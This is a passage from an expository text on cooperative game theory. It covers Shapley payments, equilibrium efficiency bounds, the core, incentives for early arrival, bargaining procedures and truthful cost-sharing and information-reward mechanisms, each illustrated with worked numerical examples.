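Without a good starting point, the loss can be much larger. Suppose $n$ users can all take either a link that costs 1 or a link that costs $n$. If they all share the expensive link, each pays 1 and would also pay 1 after moving alone to the cheap link. No one saves by moving, so they can stay there and pay $n$ times the minimum total. When no user can save by switching, the total is never more than $n$ times the minimum, because each user could switch to their route in the cheapest network and pay at most that network's whole cost.

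The example with private links works only if traffic runs one way. In a two-way network, all three users could take the cheapest private link and reach their own destinations through the free connections at the end of the shared link, for a total cost of 1/3. *Improving the H_k-Bound on the Price of Stability in Undirected Shapley Network* (2012) reports that the largest possible price of stability in two-way networks was then unknown, even for three users.

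The cost of a link may also depend on who uses it. *Sharing Non-Anonymous Costs of Multiple Resources Optimally* (2014) proves that under the Shapley rule the price of stability is still at most $H(n)$ if each new user adds less to the cost when there are already more users. If each new user instead adds more, the bound is $n$. If we assume only that the cost never falls when someone joins, the bound is $nH(n)$, which is about 29 for 10 users.

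### When at least half the value survives

The loss is much smaller when extra work never lowers the value and each player's contribution shrinks as the group grows. The data companies don't meet the first condition, because the second report destroys revenue, and a job that needs two people doesn't meet the second condition.

In *Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments* (2013), Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović studied people who divide their efforts among several projects. They prove that every equilibrium reaches at least half of the best possible value if each person receives at least their last-in contribution to each project, which is the value they add when they join after everyone else. The Shapley rule meets this condition when a person's contribution shrinks as more people join, because the last-in contribution is then the smallest of those the rule averages.

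The half comes from comparing an equilibrium with the best profile. A player who switched to their part in the best profile would be paid at least what that part adds to the others' work. Since nobody gains by switching, each player's current payment is at least as large as this addition. The additions sum to at least the gap in value between the equilibrium and the best profile, and the current payments sum to the equilibrium value. The equilibrium value is therefore at least as large as the gap, so the gap is at most half of the best value.

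The Shapley rule can lose nearly half of the best possible total. Suppose ten people can each work on a shared project or on their own side job. The project is worth 100 however many people work on it, and each side job is worth 9.90. If all ten choose the project, the total is 100 and each gets 10, so nobody gains by moving to a side job. The total would be 189.10 with one person on the project and nine on side jobs, but each of the nine would then gain by joining the project. Under the last-in rule, a second person on the project gets nothing, so exactly one person works on it in every equilibrium, which gives the best total.

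Bachrach and colleagues' result also holds when players are unsure of one another's abilities or are still learning how to play. Rules that pay only by rank meet the condition approximately, and their losses can grow with the logarithm of the number of players.

#### Fixed budgets and private costs

*Compensation Design* finds similar limits for a platform that divides a fixed budget among creators with private costs. It compares the value of each equilibrium with the highest value of any group whose total cost fits within the budget. Let $\lambda$ be the largest cost of any single creator, as a fraction of the budget.

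If the platform pays in proportion to last-in contributions, a creator $i$ who stays out of an equilibrium group $S$ would not have recovered the cost $c_i$ by joining. With a budget of $B$, this means that

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\le\frac{c_i}{B-c_i}\,v(S).$$

The costs of the best group sum to at most $B$, so its members outside $S$ could together add at most $v(S)/(1-\lambda)$. The best value is therefore at most $\frac{2-\lambda}{1-\lambda}$ times the value at any pure equilibrium.

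The limit is exact for some markets. Suppose the budget is \$100, one creator is worth 90 and has no costs, and ten others are each worth 10 and have costs of \$10. If only the first creator takes part, any other who joined would get 10/100 of the budget, or \$10, which only covers their costs. None of them gains by joining, so the platform's total value can stay at 90 when the budget could have covered everyone's costs for a total of 190, a ratio of 2.11.

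Shapley payments are at least as large as last-in payments here, so the same limit applies to any pure equilibrium under the Shapley version. But that version may have no pure equilibrium, as the example with four creators showed, so *Compensation Design* also proves limits for coarse correlated equilibria. These limits concern the average value and hold for both versions:

| Largest cost as a share of the budget | Best value ÷ value at a pure equilibrium, at most | Best value ÷ average value at a coarse correlated equilibrium, at most |
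|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.01 | 2.04 |
| 10% | 2.11 | 2.50 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 3.33 |

The true loss may be far smaller than the limit allows. For the four creators, whose largest cost is a third of the budget, the limit is 3.5, so the average value at a coarse correlated equilibrium is at least 78/3.5, about 22. But the groups in their cycle are worth between 58 and 78.

A coarse correlated equilibrium can even have a higher average value than the best affordable group. Suppose there are two creators, each worth 1 and each with a cost of \$51, and a budget of \$100. The budget covers only one of them, so the best affordable value is 1. In one equilibrium, both take part 96% of the time and exactly one takes part the rest of the time. Each creator loses \$1 when both take part, but makes up for it on the rare occasions when it collects the whole \$100. The average value is 1.96.

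#### Why no rule blind to costs does better than 2

If payments don't depend on private costs, no payment formula can guarantee the platform more than half of the value it could have had. Suppose 18 creators are each worth 1 and the budget is \$100. Nine have no costs and nine have costs of \$10.50 each, so the budget could cover the total cost of \$94.50. If the nine with no costs take part and a tenth creator joins, the platform can't tell the ten apart. A rule that treats equal contributors equally can give each at most \$10, which doesn't cover the tenth creator's costs, so that creator stays out. The platform gets 9 when it could have had 18. If it knew the costs, it could pay each of the other nine creators a little over \$10.50 to take part.

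*Compensation Design* extends this to rules that may favour some creators based on who they are. The proof starts from an equilibrium among equal creators who all have the same high cost. The budget can pay only a few of them, and those who stay out must have been offered no more than that cost. The proof then lowers the private costs, so that participants have almost none and those who stayed out have slightly more than they were offered. The platform can't see the change, so its payments and the equilibrium stay the same, but the budget could now cover at least twice as many creators. The proof applies to deterministic rules that always have a pure equilibrium.

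Losses can be larger when a single creator's cost is close to the whole budget. With $n$ creators, any rule that makes no random choices can lose a factor of $\sqrt{n-1}$. *Compensation Design* limits the expected loss to a factor of 3 by choosing randomly between two rules before the creators decide. With probability 1/3, the creator who would produce the most value alone gets the entire budget, and otherwise the platform uses the last-in version. This bound assumes that indifferent creators do what is best for the platform.

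The limits also depend on the value function. *Compensation Design* considers a broader class in which a group's value is the highest total it gets under any of several price lists. A small valuable group can then be hidden among many ordinary ones, so no rule that evaluates a manageable number of groups can keep the loss at coarse correlated equilibria much below the square root of the number of creators.

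If some creators reduce the total value, a platform that can pay creators but not charge them has no guarantee limiting how much value is lost, because a harmful creator with no costs loses nothing by taking part. The Shapley rule of Feldman and colleagues keeps such creators out by charging them.

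## Will players accept these payments?

A player who stays out gets nothing under the Shapley rule, so no one has to accept a negative payment. That is enough for players whose only alternative is to do nothing. But a helper who can do the same work elsewhere, or two helpers who can open their own shop, may still decline. If the payer pays each person on arrival, even players who are happy with the amount may delay, because arriving later may pay more.

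### Earning more alone

As before, let $u(J)$ be the value that the group $J$ adds. Suppose a group can keep this value if it leaves. Player $i$ would then refuse any payment below $u(\{i\})$.

In a *superadditive* game, the Shapley value never pays a player less than the player could earn alone. A game is superadditive if $u(S)+u(T)\le u(S\cup T)$ whenever $S$ and $T$ have no members in common, so groups never lose value by merging. When player $i$ joins a group $J$, the value therefore rises from $u(J)$ to at least $u(J)+u(\{i\})$. The player's credit is at least $u(\{i\})$ in every order, so the average credit, which is the player's payment, is also at least $u(\{i\})$.

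Many games are superadditive because the members of a merged group can go on working separately. Superadditivity fails when people get in each other's way. If two helpers would add 10 each alone but only 15 together, the Shapley rule pays them 7.50 each, and both would earn more working separately. Their refusal to work together does no harm, since they produce 20 apart. The two data companies whose reports cancel out are a more extreme case, because the rule charges them both.

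The proof uses the condition only for mergers between a group and one newcomer. *Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games* (Aziz, Guo and Sun, 2025) shows that this weaker condition is necessary and sufficient for paying each player at least what they would earn alone when players arrive one at a time and keep whatever they have received. If the players already present hold all of $u(J)$, a newcomer $i$ can get at most the increase in value, so no rule can pay them $u(\{i\})$ when the increase is smaller than that.

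### Leaving as a group

A payment can be good enough for each player and still too low for a group. The *core* is the set of payments that no group would refuse. The payments $x_i$ must sum to $u(N)$, and every group $J$ must get at least what it could produce by itself:

$$\sum_{i\in J}x_i\ge u(J).$$

According to Serrano, the economist Francis Edgeworth had the idea in 1881, and Gillies brought it into game theory in 1959.

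Shapley payments can fall outside the core. In Shapley's glove game, for example, one player owns a left glove, two players each own a right glove, and a pair is worth 1. The left-glove owner completes a pair in four of the six orders, whenever they do not come first. Each right-glove owner completes a pair in only one order, when they arrive second, just after the left-glove owner. The payments are therefore 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The left-glove owner and one right-glove owner together get 5/6, but they could leave and share 1.

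The core contains only the competitive division, which pays 1 to the left glove and 0 to each right glove. In general, a core payment cannot exceed the player's last-in contribution, because the other players must get at least what they could produce without that player. Each right glove has a last-in contribution of 0, so a division that pays it 1/6 is not in the core.

In some games the core is empty, so under any payment rule some group will want to leave. Suppose a job is worth 36 and any two of three helpers can do it. The Shapley rule pays each helper 12, so each pair gets 24 but could earn 36 without the third helper. No other division works either. Each helper belongs to two pairs, so the three pairs' payments always sum to 72, but the core requires 108. Bondareva and Shapley found a general test, which Serrano explains as a timetable. Each player divides their time among groups,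 and a group works only when all its members are there. The core is empty exactly when some timetable produces more than everybody working together. Here each pair can work half the time, which produces 54, more than the 36 that all three produce together.

### When contributions grow with the group

The Shapley payments always lie in the core of a convex game, such as the shop, where a player's contribution never falls as the group grows. Shapley (1965) proved this in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, and Oyama (2023) gives a short version of the argument in *Cores of Convex Games*.

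The players can arrive in any order, and $J$ can be any group of them. If only the members of $J$ had come, in the same order, their credits would have summed to $u(J)$. In the full order, each of them joins the same people and possibly others, so each credit is at least as large. Together, the members of $J$ therefore get at least $u(J)$ in every order, and so also on average.

In the shop, the Shapley payments leave every group with more than it would add by itself:

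| Group | Shapley payments | Added earnings by itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 |
| B | 11 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 0 |
| A and B | 31 | 24 |
| A and C | 25 | 18 |
| B and C | 16 | 6 |

The glove game is superadditive but not convex. A right glove adds 1 to the left glove alone, but nothing if the left glove already has a right glove with it.

An owner who keeps part of the value has less room before helpers would do better by leaving. If a pair of helpers could earn its added value elsewhere, the owner would have to pay at least 24/31, or about 77%, of the Shapley payments to keep A and B. If all three helpers could earn the 36 without the shop, any cut would make them leave. But outside options are often much weaker. The data companies studied by Feldman and colleagues cannot auction the website's advertising slot themselves, so for them the core matters less than the option of staying silent.

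### Paying players as they arrive

Suppose the owner pays each helper on arrival the amount by which earnings rise. Each helper's average payment over all arrival orders is unchanged, but the helpers can choose when to come. C gets 0 for joining first and 12 for joining last, so C waits. A and B also earn most by coming last, and if all three wait, the owner gets no help.

*Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* (Lim, 2026) models this problem with a payer who offers entry to one randomly chosen outsider at a time. The player can accept or defer. After a deferral, another randomly chosen outsider enters, and the first player may get a later offer. Everybody must join eventually. A *payment flow* specifies what each player receives at every possible entry, and the payments at each entry must sum to the value that entry adds. The *Shapley flow* gives the whole amount to the entrant. A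 flow is *voluntary* if accepting at once is always a best choice when the others do the same.

In the shop, the Shapley flow is not voluntary, because C can gain by deferring. If C gets the first offer, accepting it pays 0. Deferring once and then accepting the next offer pays 6 or 12 if A has already come and 0 or 12 if only B has, for an average of 7.50. Deferring every time pays 12.

Lim proves that the Shapley flow is voluntary if a player's contribution never increases as the group grows. In a convex game, it is voluntary only if each player always contributes the same amount. The growth in contributions that keeps the Shapley payments in the core therefore also makes players wait when the payer pays them as they arrive.

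#### Paying changes in an account

A payer can keep the Shapley payments and remove players' reason to delay joining. Lim's construction divides the value of each possible group among its members. When somebody joins, the payer pays everyone in the group the change in their share. Each player's payments add up to their share in the full group, regardless of when they joined. The full group's value can be divided in any way, including according to the Shapley payments.

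In the shop, each helper's account could hold their Shapley payment for the group present so far. Suppose C comes first, then A, then B. C gets 0 on arrival. When A joins, A gets 15 and C gets 3. When B joins, B gets 11, A gets 5 more and C gets 2 more. The totals are 20 for A, 11 for B and 5 for C, as in any other order.

Nobody has to return money here or in any other convex game. A newcomer can only enlarge the set of people who come before a given player in an order, and in a convex game this never lowers the player's marginal contribution, so their average credit never falls. But in the glove game, a right-glove owner who has joined the left-glove owner receives 1/2. When the other right-glove owner arrives, this share falls to 1/6, and the first has to pay back 1/3.

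These accounts make players indifferent about when to join, so even a small cost of coming early would lead them to wait again. Lim also works out the voluntary flow that departs least from the Shapley flow. For a job that needs two people, this flow pays half the value to the person already there and half to the entrant.

The result can be less intuitive with three players. Suppose they are identical and add nothing alone, 6 in a pair and 12 together. By Lim's formulas, the closest flow pays a total of 4 to the first to join, 5.20 to the second and 2.80 to the third. A player who gives up first place is equally likely to come second or third, and so gets 4 on average, the same as for joining first. But a player who could choose to come second would still wait, so the result depends on the payer controlling the order.

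Simpler flows can change the final division. For example, a job worth 1 needs A and B, and C adds nothing. If the people already present must split equally whatever the entrant does not get, the closest voluntary flow pays A and B 11/24 each on average and pays C 1/12. A and B would then do better by leaving together.

#### When the payer cannot take money back

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cooperative Games*, study games in which players choose when to join and the payer cannot take money back. They require that a player's total payment never falls as others join, that no player gains by arriving later, and that each player's payment, averaged over all arrival orders, equals their Shapley payment. Paying players their marginal contributions on arrival meets all three requirements exactly when a player's marginal contribution is never larger when more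 players have already joined.

No rule meets all three requirements in the glove game. If the left glove arrives first or second, there is a pair by the second arrival, and the payer must share out the whole 1 without knowing whether anyone else will come. The Shapley payments for two people who need each other are 1/2 each, so the left-glove owner must average 1/2 over these four orders. To average 2/3 over all six, the owner must get the full 1 in both orders where the left glove comes last, so the owner gains by waiting. Among three-player games whose values are only 0 or 1 and never fall as players join, this is the only kind for which the three requirements conflict.

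For other games of this type, one rule gives the whole value to the first to arrive of the players without whom the value would disappear. This rule works whenever any rule can, but in the single order that actually occurs, its payments may be far from the Shapley payments. In *Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games*, Ge, Zhang and Zhao (2025) try to narrow this gap by dividing the value among all the players who are indispensable when it appears.

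Splitting the payment equally among the indispensable players can reward a player for delaying. Suppose a job needs A, B, and either C or D, and they arrive in the order C, A, B, D. B completes the job and gets a third of the payment. If B waits until D arrives, C is no longer indispensable, and B gets half. The improved rule calculates B's share as if B had arrived as soon as the job could be completed, so B gets a third either way.

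A payer can also use a rule whose payments don't average to the Shapley value. Aziz and colleagues analyse one that splits each increase equally among everybody present. In the shop, C would get 15 by arriving before A and B, 9 by arriving between them and 4 by arriving after them, so C has a reason to come early. But averaged over all arrival orders, A would get about 15.17 instead of the Shapley value of 20, and C would get 9.17 instead of 5. The rule also pays people who add nothing, so Aziz and colleagues design other rules that exclude those people, still reward early arrival and need only about $n^2$ evaluations.

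If players' marginal contributions shrink as the group grows, the payer can pay each player what they added when they joined. Nobody gains by joining late, and the payer needs only one evaluation per arrival. If contributions grow, the payer should pay each player their average marginal contribution, either at the end or through accounts that rise as people join. A payer who cannot evaluate every group could wait until everybody has worked, then draw one random order and pay each player what they add in that order, because nobody can improve their place in it by waiting.

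### Sharing costs among people who arrive over time

The same problem arises when early customers pay to start a service. Suppose it costs a factory 100 to serve one customer, 150 to serve two and 180 to serve three. If each customer pays the cost they add, the first pays 100 and the third pays 30, so customers wait for one another to join. The factory can instead charge each customer the Shapley share for the group so far, which is 100 for one customer, 75 each for two and 60 each for three, and refund earlier customers as their shares fall. Nobody's share rises as others join, and joining late doesn't reduce what a customer ends up paying.

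This works because each customer adds less cost than the one before. If each adds more, charging newcomers the cost they add works instead. *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cost Sharing* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the remaining cases by proving that some rule meets all three requirements for every cost function that never falls as customers join. Here, the requirement that payments never fall becomes a requirement that shares never rise. Costs are easier to share than value because the payer can charge a newcomer more than the cost they add and use the money for refunds.

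The method rearranges the order in which customers arrived and charges each one the cost they would have added in the new order. Different arrival orders always give different new orders, so each customer's average charge is still their Shapley share. Suppose a cost of 1 arises if A is a customer, or if both B and C are. If A comes first, A pays 1. When B comes, the method places B ahead of A, and A still pays. When C comes, the method places C between B and A. The cost now arises when C joins B, so C pays 1 and A gets a full refund. For general costs, the method splits the cost into layers that are either incurred or not, and applies the same procedure to each.

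C might well refuse, because C pays the whole cost even though C's arrival added nothing to it and C alone would have cost nothing. In the factory, the method charges the last customer the full 180, although serving that customer alone would cost 100. Zhang and colleagues assume that customers will come and choose only when, and they leave a more even division within each order to future work. When each customer adds less to the cost than the one before, the factory can avoid this overcharge by charging the Shapley share as customers arrive, because nobody then pays more than the cost of being served alone.

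## What if the payer does not know the values?

The Shapley formula needs the value of every group, but the shop's owner sees only one, the 136 in the till when all three help. Sampling doesn't remove the problem, because the owner must still find out what each sampled group would have earned. The helpers may know, but they have reason to lie. For example, the formula subtracts a third of what A and B would earn without C from C's payment, so C gains 1 for every 3 that C persuades the owner to take off that figure.

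### When the players know the values

An owner who trusts the helpers to know the values can hand over the 36 and let them divide it under fixed rules. In *Bargaining and Value*, Hart and Mas-Colell (1996) analysed rules that lead self-interested players to the Shapley payments on average. In the simplest version, a randomly chosen player proposes a division. If all the others accept, the division takes effect. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves, and the others start again with what they can earn together without the proposer.

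We can find the result by working backwards. Suppose only A and B are left, with 24 to divide. If B refuses A's proposal, A leaves and B earns 6 alone, so A offers B 6 and keeps 18. If B proposes, B offers A 12 and keeps 12. Since each is equally likely to propose, A expects 15 and B expects 9. In the same way, A and C would expect 15 and 3, and B and C would expect 6 and 0.

With all three present, the proposer offers each of the others what they would expect after a refusal and keeps the rest:

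| Proposer | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| C | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| Average | 20 | 11 | 5 |

The proposer keeps their last-in contribution, because that is what the others lose if they refuse. These strategies form a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, meaning that nobody would gain by changing their plan at any stage, including stages that play never reaches. The owner doesn't need to know what A and B would earn without C, but must be willing to run the shop without C after a refusal and pay out what A and B then earn. Otherwise A and B would have no reason to accept C's claim to 12.

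The division depends heavily on who proposes, but a milder penalty for refusal reduces the difference. Suppose that after a refusal, the same group continues with a new random proposer nine times out of ten, and the old proposer leaves one time in ten. A formula in *A strategic approach for the discounted Shapley values* (Calvo and Gutiérrez-López, 2014) then gives a proposal in which A, as proposer, keeps 21 and offers B 10.50 and C 4.50. The averages over the three proposers are still 20 for A, 11 for B and 5 for C. As the risk of leaving falls towards zero, every proposal approaches these averages.

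The result depends on who risks being forced out after a refusal. If it is a randomly chosen responder instead of the proposer, the average payments are an equal split. If the two cases are equally likely, the average payments are halfway between the equal split and the Shapley payments. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López prove that payments also become more equal if players value money less the later it comes, because a refusal then hurts the proposer through delay as well. For example, if a payment one round later is worth 10/11 as much and the risk of leaving is one in ten, the shop's average payments are 15.25, 11.50 and 9.25.

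#### Bidding for the proposer's role

In *Bidding for the Surplus* (1999), Perez-Castrillo and Wettstein removed luck by letting players bid to be the proposer. Each player offers an amount to each of the others. A player's net bid is the sum of these offers minus the sum of what the others offer them. The player with the highest net bid becomes the proposer, with ties broken at random, pays the offered amounts, and proposes a division. If the proposal is refused, the proposer leaves with what they can earn alone, minus the bids already paid, and the others hold a new round.

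In equilibrium, a player's bid to another is the amount by which the other's Shapley payment would fall if the bidder left. A and B bid 5 to each other, as do A and C, and B and C bid 2 to each other. By balanced contributions, the two bids in each pair are equal, so every net bid is zero and the proposer is chosen at random. If A is chosen, A pays 10 in bids, offers B 6 and C 0, and keeps 20. B ends up with 5 + 6 = 11 and C with 5. If C is chosen, C pays 5 to A and 2 to B, offers them 15 and 9, and keeps 5. A, B and C receive 20, 11 and 5 whoever proposes.

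If A raised the bid to B from 5 to 6, A would win the role but end up with 19. If A lowered it to 4, B would win, and A would get 5 + 15 = 20 as before.

The proof assumes that when a player joins a group, they earn at least as much together as the group and the player could earn separately. The 2001 version of *Bidding for the surplus* drops this assumption by letting the players form several groups, so helpers who get in each other's way can work separately.

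#### Price, accept and choose

Players may also have to decide what to do, not only how to divide the proceeds. Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division*, describe two sisters, Sophia and Victoria, who have inherited a firm. They know each other's preferences, but the arbitrator who must approve their decision does not. Suppose the options are worth the following to them, in millions:

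| | Sell | Merge | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Victoria | 0 | 7 | 12 |
| Total | 10 | 16 | 12 |

Sophia sets a price for each of the three options, and the prices must sum to zero. Victoria can accept the prices, choose an option and pay Sophia its price, or she can reject them and choose an option without payment. If the price is negative, Sophia pays Victoria.

Victoria can get 12 by rejecting the prices and keeping the firm, so Sophia must make the merger worth 12 to her. Sophia sets the merger's price at −5 and the other two prices at 2.50. The merger then gives Victoria 7 + 5 = 12, while keeping the firm at Sophia's price would give her only 9.50. They merge, and Sophia ends up with 9 − 5 = 4, which equals the 16 − 12 she adds to the total by taking part.

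If Victoria sets the prices, Sophia gets 10 and Victoria gets 6. If a coin toss decides who sets them, Sophia therefore gets 7 and Victoria 9 on average. These are the Shapley payments in a game where each sister's value alone is the value of her favourite option, because she can choose that option by rejecting the prices. The sisters can get the same result without the coin toss if each names the compensation she wants for setting the prices. In equilibrium both ask for 3, and the one who sets the prices collects it from the other.

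Victoria's right to reject the prices matters a lot. In an earlier procedure by Echenique and Núñez, she must accept them, and she gets only the average of her three values, about 6.33. Sophia gets the other 9.67. With more players, each sets prices for the next and may cancel all earlier prices. Funaki and colleagues prove that every equilibrium selects the option with the highest total value, and that a random order of players gives the Shapley payments on average.

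These results assume that players know one another's values exactly. As Funaki and colleagues note, Aghion and co-authors showed in 2012 that many procedures built on this assumption no longer guarantee the intended outcome once players are unsure of those values.

#### What students did

Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of choosing a proposer through a bidding procedure*, tested simplified versions of the two bargaining procedures on 164 students in Osaka. Groups of four divided 100 or 200 points, and a rejected proposer always left. All four agreed in 97 of 168 groups when the proposer was chosen at random, but in only 67 of 160 when the players bid for the role. In the two games worth 200 points, groups without bidding earned 85.8% and 87.1% of the available points, compared with 74.7% and 78.8% with bidding. In the two games worth 100 points, the differences were not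 statistically significant.

In theory, bidding should have made every division match the Shapley payments. But players who won the bidding claimed more for themselves than randomly chosen proposers did, and other players rejected the winners' proposals more often. Chessa and colleagues suggest that the winners felt entitled to a larger share.

Groups that did agree mostly ignored the differences in what players contributed. These are the average payments in one game worth 200 points:

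| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley payment | 22.08 | 52.08 | 54.58 | 71.25 |
| Random proposer | 45.88 | 51.32 | 49.72 | 53.08 |
| Bidding | 50.76 | 49.18 | 51.18 | 48.88 |

In another game, one player added nothing to any group, so that player's Shapley payment is zero. The player still averaged 11 of the 100 points without bidding and 22 with bidding.

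In *An experimental Nash program* (2023), Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues found that groups agreed more often when bargaining had fewer rules. They let students propose, withdraw and approve divisions freely for at least five minutes while chatting online. All the players who could add value agreed in 133 of 168 of these groups, compared with 99 of 160 under Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure. But groups that could chat also split the points equally more often. A payer who wants people to agree could let them talk, but they probably won't agree on the Shapley payments.

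A 2025 experiment tested the price, accept and choose procedure in an easier setting, with only two players and two options. According to Funaki and colleagues, the players usually chose the option with the highest total.

### When each player knows only their own value

Suppose three neighbours could share a project that costs 12 however many of them use it. The payer knows the cost but not what the project is worth to each neighbour, and the neighbours don't know one another's values, so the payer asks for bids. Ideally, nobody would gain by lying, the project would go ahead whenever it was worth more to the neighbours together than it cost, and the payments would total exactly 12. Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, credit Green, Kohlberg and Laffont with the 1976 proof that no rule can achieve all three.

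People will bid honestly only if their price depends on the other bids and not their own. Otherwise, they would name whichever successful bid gave the lowest price. If the project is to go ahead exactly when the bids add up to at least 12, each person must pay the smallest bid that would still have been enough. With bids of 7, 5 and 3, the first person pays 12 − 8 = 4, the second pays 12 − 10 = 2 and the third pays 12 − 12 = 0. These are known as Clarke payments, and they total 6, which leaves the payer 6 short.

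The payer could try to cover the gap with fixed charges that depend only on other people's bids, since these don't affect anyone's reason to be honest. Two neighbours are enough to show that this fails. Suppose each may value the project at 4 or at 10:

- If both bid 10, each pays 2, so the fixed charges must raise the other 8.
- If one bids 10 and the other 4, they pay 8 and 2, so the charges must raise 2.
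- If both bid 4, there is no project, so the charges must total 0.

Each neighbour has one charge for when the other bids 10 and another for when the other bids 4, which makes four charges in total. The two cases where the bids match include each charge once, so the four charges must sum to 8 + 0 = 8. The two cases where the bids differ also include each charge once, so the same four charges must sum to 2 + 2 = 4. No set of charges can satisfy both.

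#### Giving up some value

Moulin and Shenker recommend keeping bids honest and having payments exactly cover the cost, while accepting that a worthwhile project may sometimes fail. Their procedure starts with everybody, calculates each person's Shapley share of the cost, and drops anyone who bid less than their share. It then recalculates the shares for those who remain, and repeats until nobody drops out.

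With bids of 7, 5 and 3, the first share is 4, so the person who bid 3 leaves. The share rises to 6, and the person who bid 5 leaves. The last person would have to pay the full cost of 12, which is more than 7. The project fails even though the bids total 15, so the neighbours lose a net gain of 3.

Honest bidding is still best, because a bid decides only whether the bidder stays in, and shares never fall when others leave. The third neighbour could bid 4 and save the project, but would then pay 4 for something worth 3. Someone who bids too low can only lose a service that was worth its price. Shapley shares never fall when others leave if the cost function is *submodular*, which means that a new user adds no more to the cost of a larger group than to the cost of a smaller group within it.

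Moulin and Shenker also prove that no group can coordinate false bids so that some members gain and none loses. The result doesn't rule out bribes. If the third neighbour bids 4, the first gains 3 and the second gains 1. The first could pay the third 1.50 to do it, and all three would gain.

Clarke payments are easier for groups to exploit, even without bribes. If the first two neighbours both bid 12, either bid alone is enough to pay for the project, so everyone's price falls to zero and the payer has to cover the full 12.

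#### The smallest worst loss

The procedure works with any way of sharing the cost in which shares never fall when people leave. For example, the payer could rank the neighbours and charge the full 12 to the highest-ranked person still in. If all three value the project at just under 12, they drop out one after another, and the neighbours lose almost 24, which is their total value of almost 36 minus the cost of 12. With Shapley shares, the worst loss is almost 10, which happens, for example, when the values are just under 12, 6 and 4 (almost 22 in total). Moulin and Shenker prove that for every submodular cost, no other way of sharing of this kind has a smaller worst loss.

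To see why, suppose people leave one at a time, each because their value is just below their share at that moment. The project then fails, and the loss is almost the sum of those shares minus the cost. Averaged over all orders of leaving, the sum of the shares is the same for every way of sharing the cost, because the shares of any group add up to that group's cost. With Shapley shares, the sum is also the same in every order, because each share is the fall in Hart and Mas-Colell's potential when that person leaves. For the neighbours, the sum is 22. Any other way of sharing also averages 22, so its sum is at least 22 in some order.

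This guarantee is about the worst case, and another way of sharing the cost may lose less for particular bids. The worst loss also grows with the number of people. For a project with a fixed cost, it is almost 1.08 times the cost with four people and 4.2 times the cost with 100. Somebody has to cover the shortfall under Clarke payments, but it can never exceed the cost.

### When players hold information about an uncertain event

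Sometimes nobody knows the values until an uncertain event happens. Suppose a payer wants to know whether a machine will fail this week and offers money for useful information. The payer can measure the information's value by how much it improves a prediction.

A *proper scoring rule* pays a forecaster in a way that makes an honest probability the best report. In *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2009), Conitzer uses such rules to reward several people at once. One example is the quadratic rule, which pays $1-(x-p)^2$, where $p$ is the reported probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Someone who believes that the probability is $q$ expects

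$$1-q(1-q)-(p-q)^2,$$

which is largest when $p=q$.

In Conitzer's mechanism, the players report what they know, not a probability. The payer calculates the probability that each group's reports imply and scores that probability once the outcome is known. A group's value is the amount by which its reports improve the score, and each player gets the Shapley payment in the game with these values.

Suppose the payer starts with a 50% estimate that the machine will fail. The first player's information alone would raise the estimate to 80%, the second player's alone would raise it to 60%, and both together would raise it to 90%. The payer multiplies the quadratic score by \$100, so if the machine fails, the four estimates score \$75, \$96, \$84 and \$99. The first player adds \$21 when coming first and \$15 when coming second, and gets the average, \$18. The second player adds \$9 or \$3 and gets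 \$6. Together they get \$24, the whole improvement from \$75 to \$99. If the machine doesn't fail, the first player owes \$42 and the second owes \$14, because their information raised the estimated chance of a failure that didn't happen.

The mechanism can also reward information that is useless by itself. In an example from Conitzer, two people each see one of two fair coins, and the question is whether the coins match. Each still thinks the chance of a match is 50%, so a market where they trade on their own beliefs stays at 50%. But their reports together determine the answer. With the \$100 quadratic rule, the score rises from \$75 to \$100, and each person gets \$12.50.

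#### Why players report honestly

In any order, a player's payment is the score after their report minus the score before it. They can't change the earlier score, so they do best by making the new estimate as accurate as possible, which an honest report does. Since honest reporting is best in every order, it is also best for the average payment. The argument assumes that the other players are honest, that players care about their average payment, and that the reports are *consistent*, meaning that the payer's estimate from any group's reports matches the chance of the event given everything those players observed.

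Silence can break this condition. Suppose an engineer would notice 90% of coming failures and could confirm that a sound machine is sound half the time. If she finds nothing, the chance of failure is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.5}=\frac16.$$

If the payer takes "I found nothing" to mean no information, the estimate stays at 50%, which scores 0.75. The engineer would do better by claiming that the machine is sound, which would score 1 with probability 5/6. The payer can correct this by treating "I found nothing" as evidence and lowering the estimate to 1/6. An honest report then has an expected score of about 0.86, compared with 0.83 for the lie.

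Honesty is best only while players don't know what the others know. If the second player learned the first player's information, they could report it as their own and earn more in the orders where they come first. Conitzer also analyses the last-in version, under which honesty remains best even for someone who knows all the other reports, as long as those are honest. When the machine fails in the example, the last-in version pays \$15 and \$3, together \$6 less than the improvement.

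The payer also needs to know how likely the event is for every possible combination of reports. Conitzer considers this impractical and proposes that some people supply facts, such as the mood among a candidate's staff, while others with experience of past campaigns trade on what those facts imply. In his sketch, the payer pays the first group in a single fixed order, so the traders have to produce only one new estimate for each report. For 10 reports, that makes 11 estimates including the starting one, while exact Shapley payments would need 1,024.
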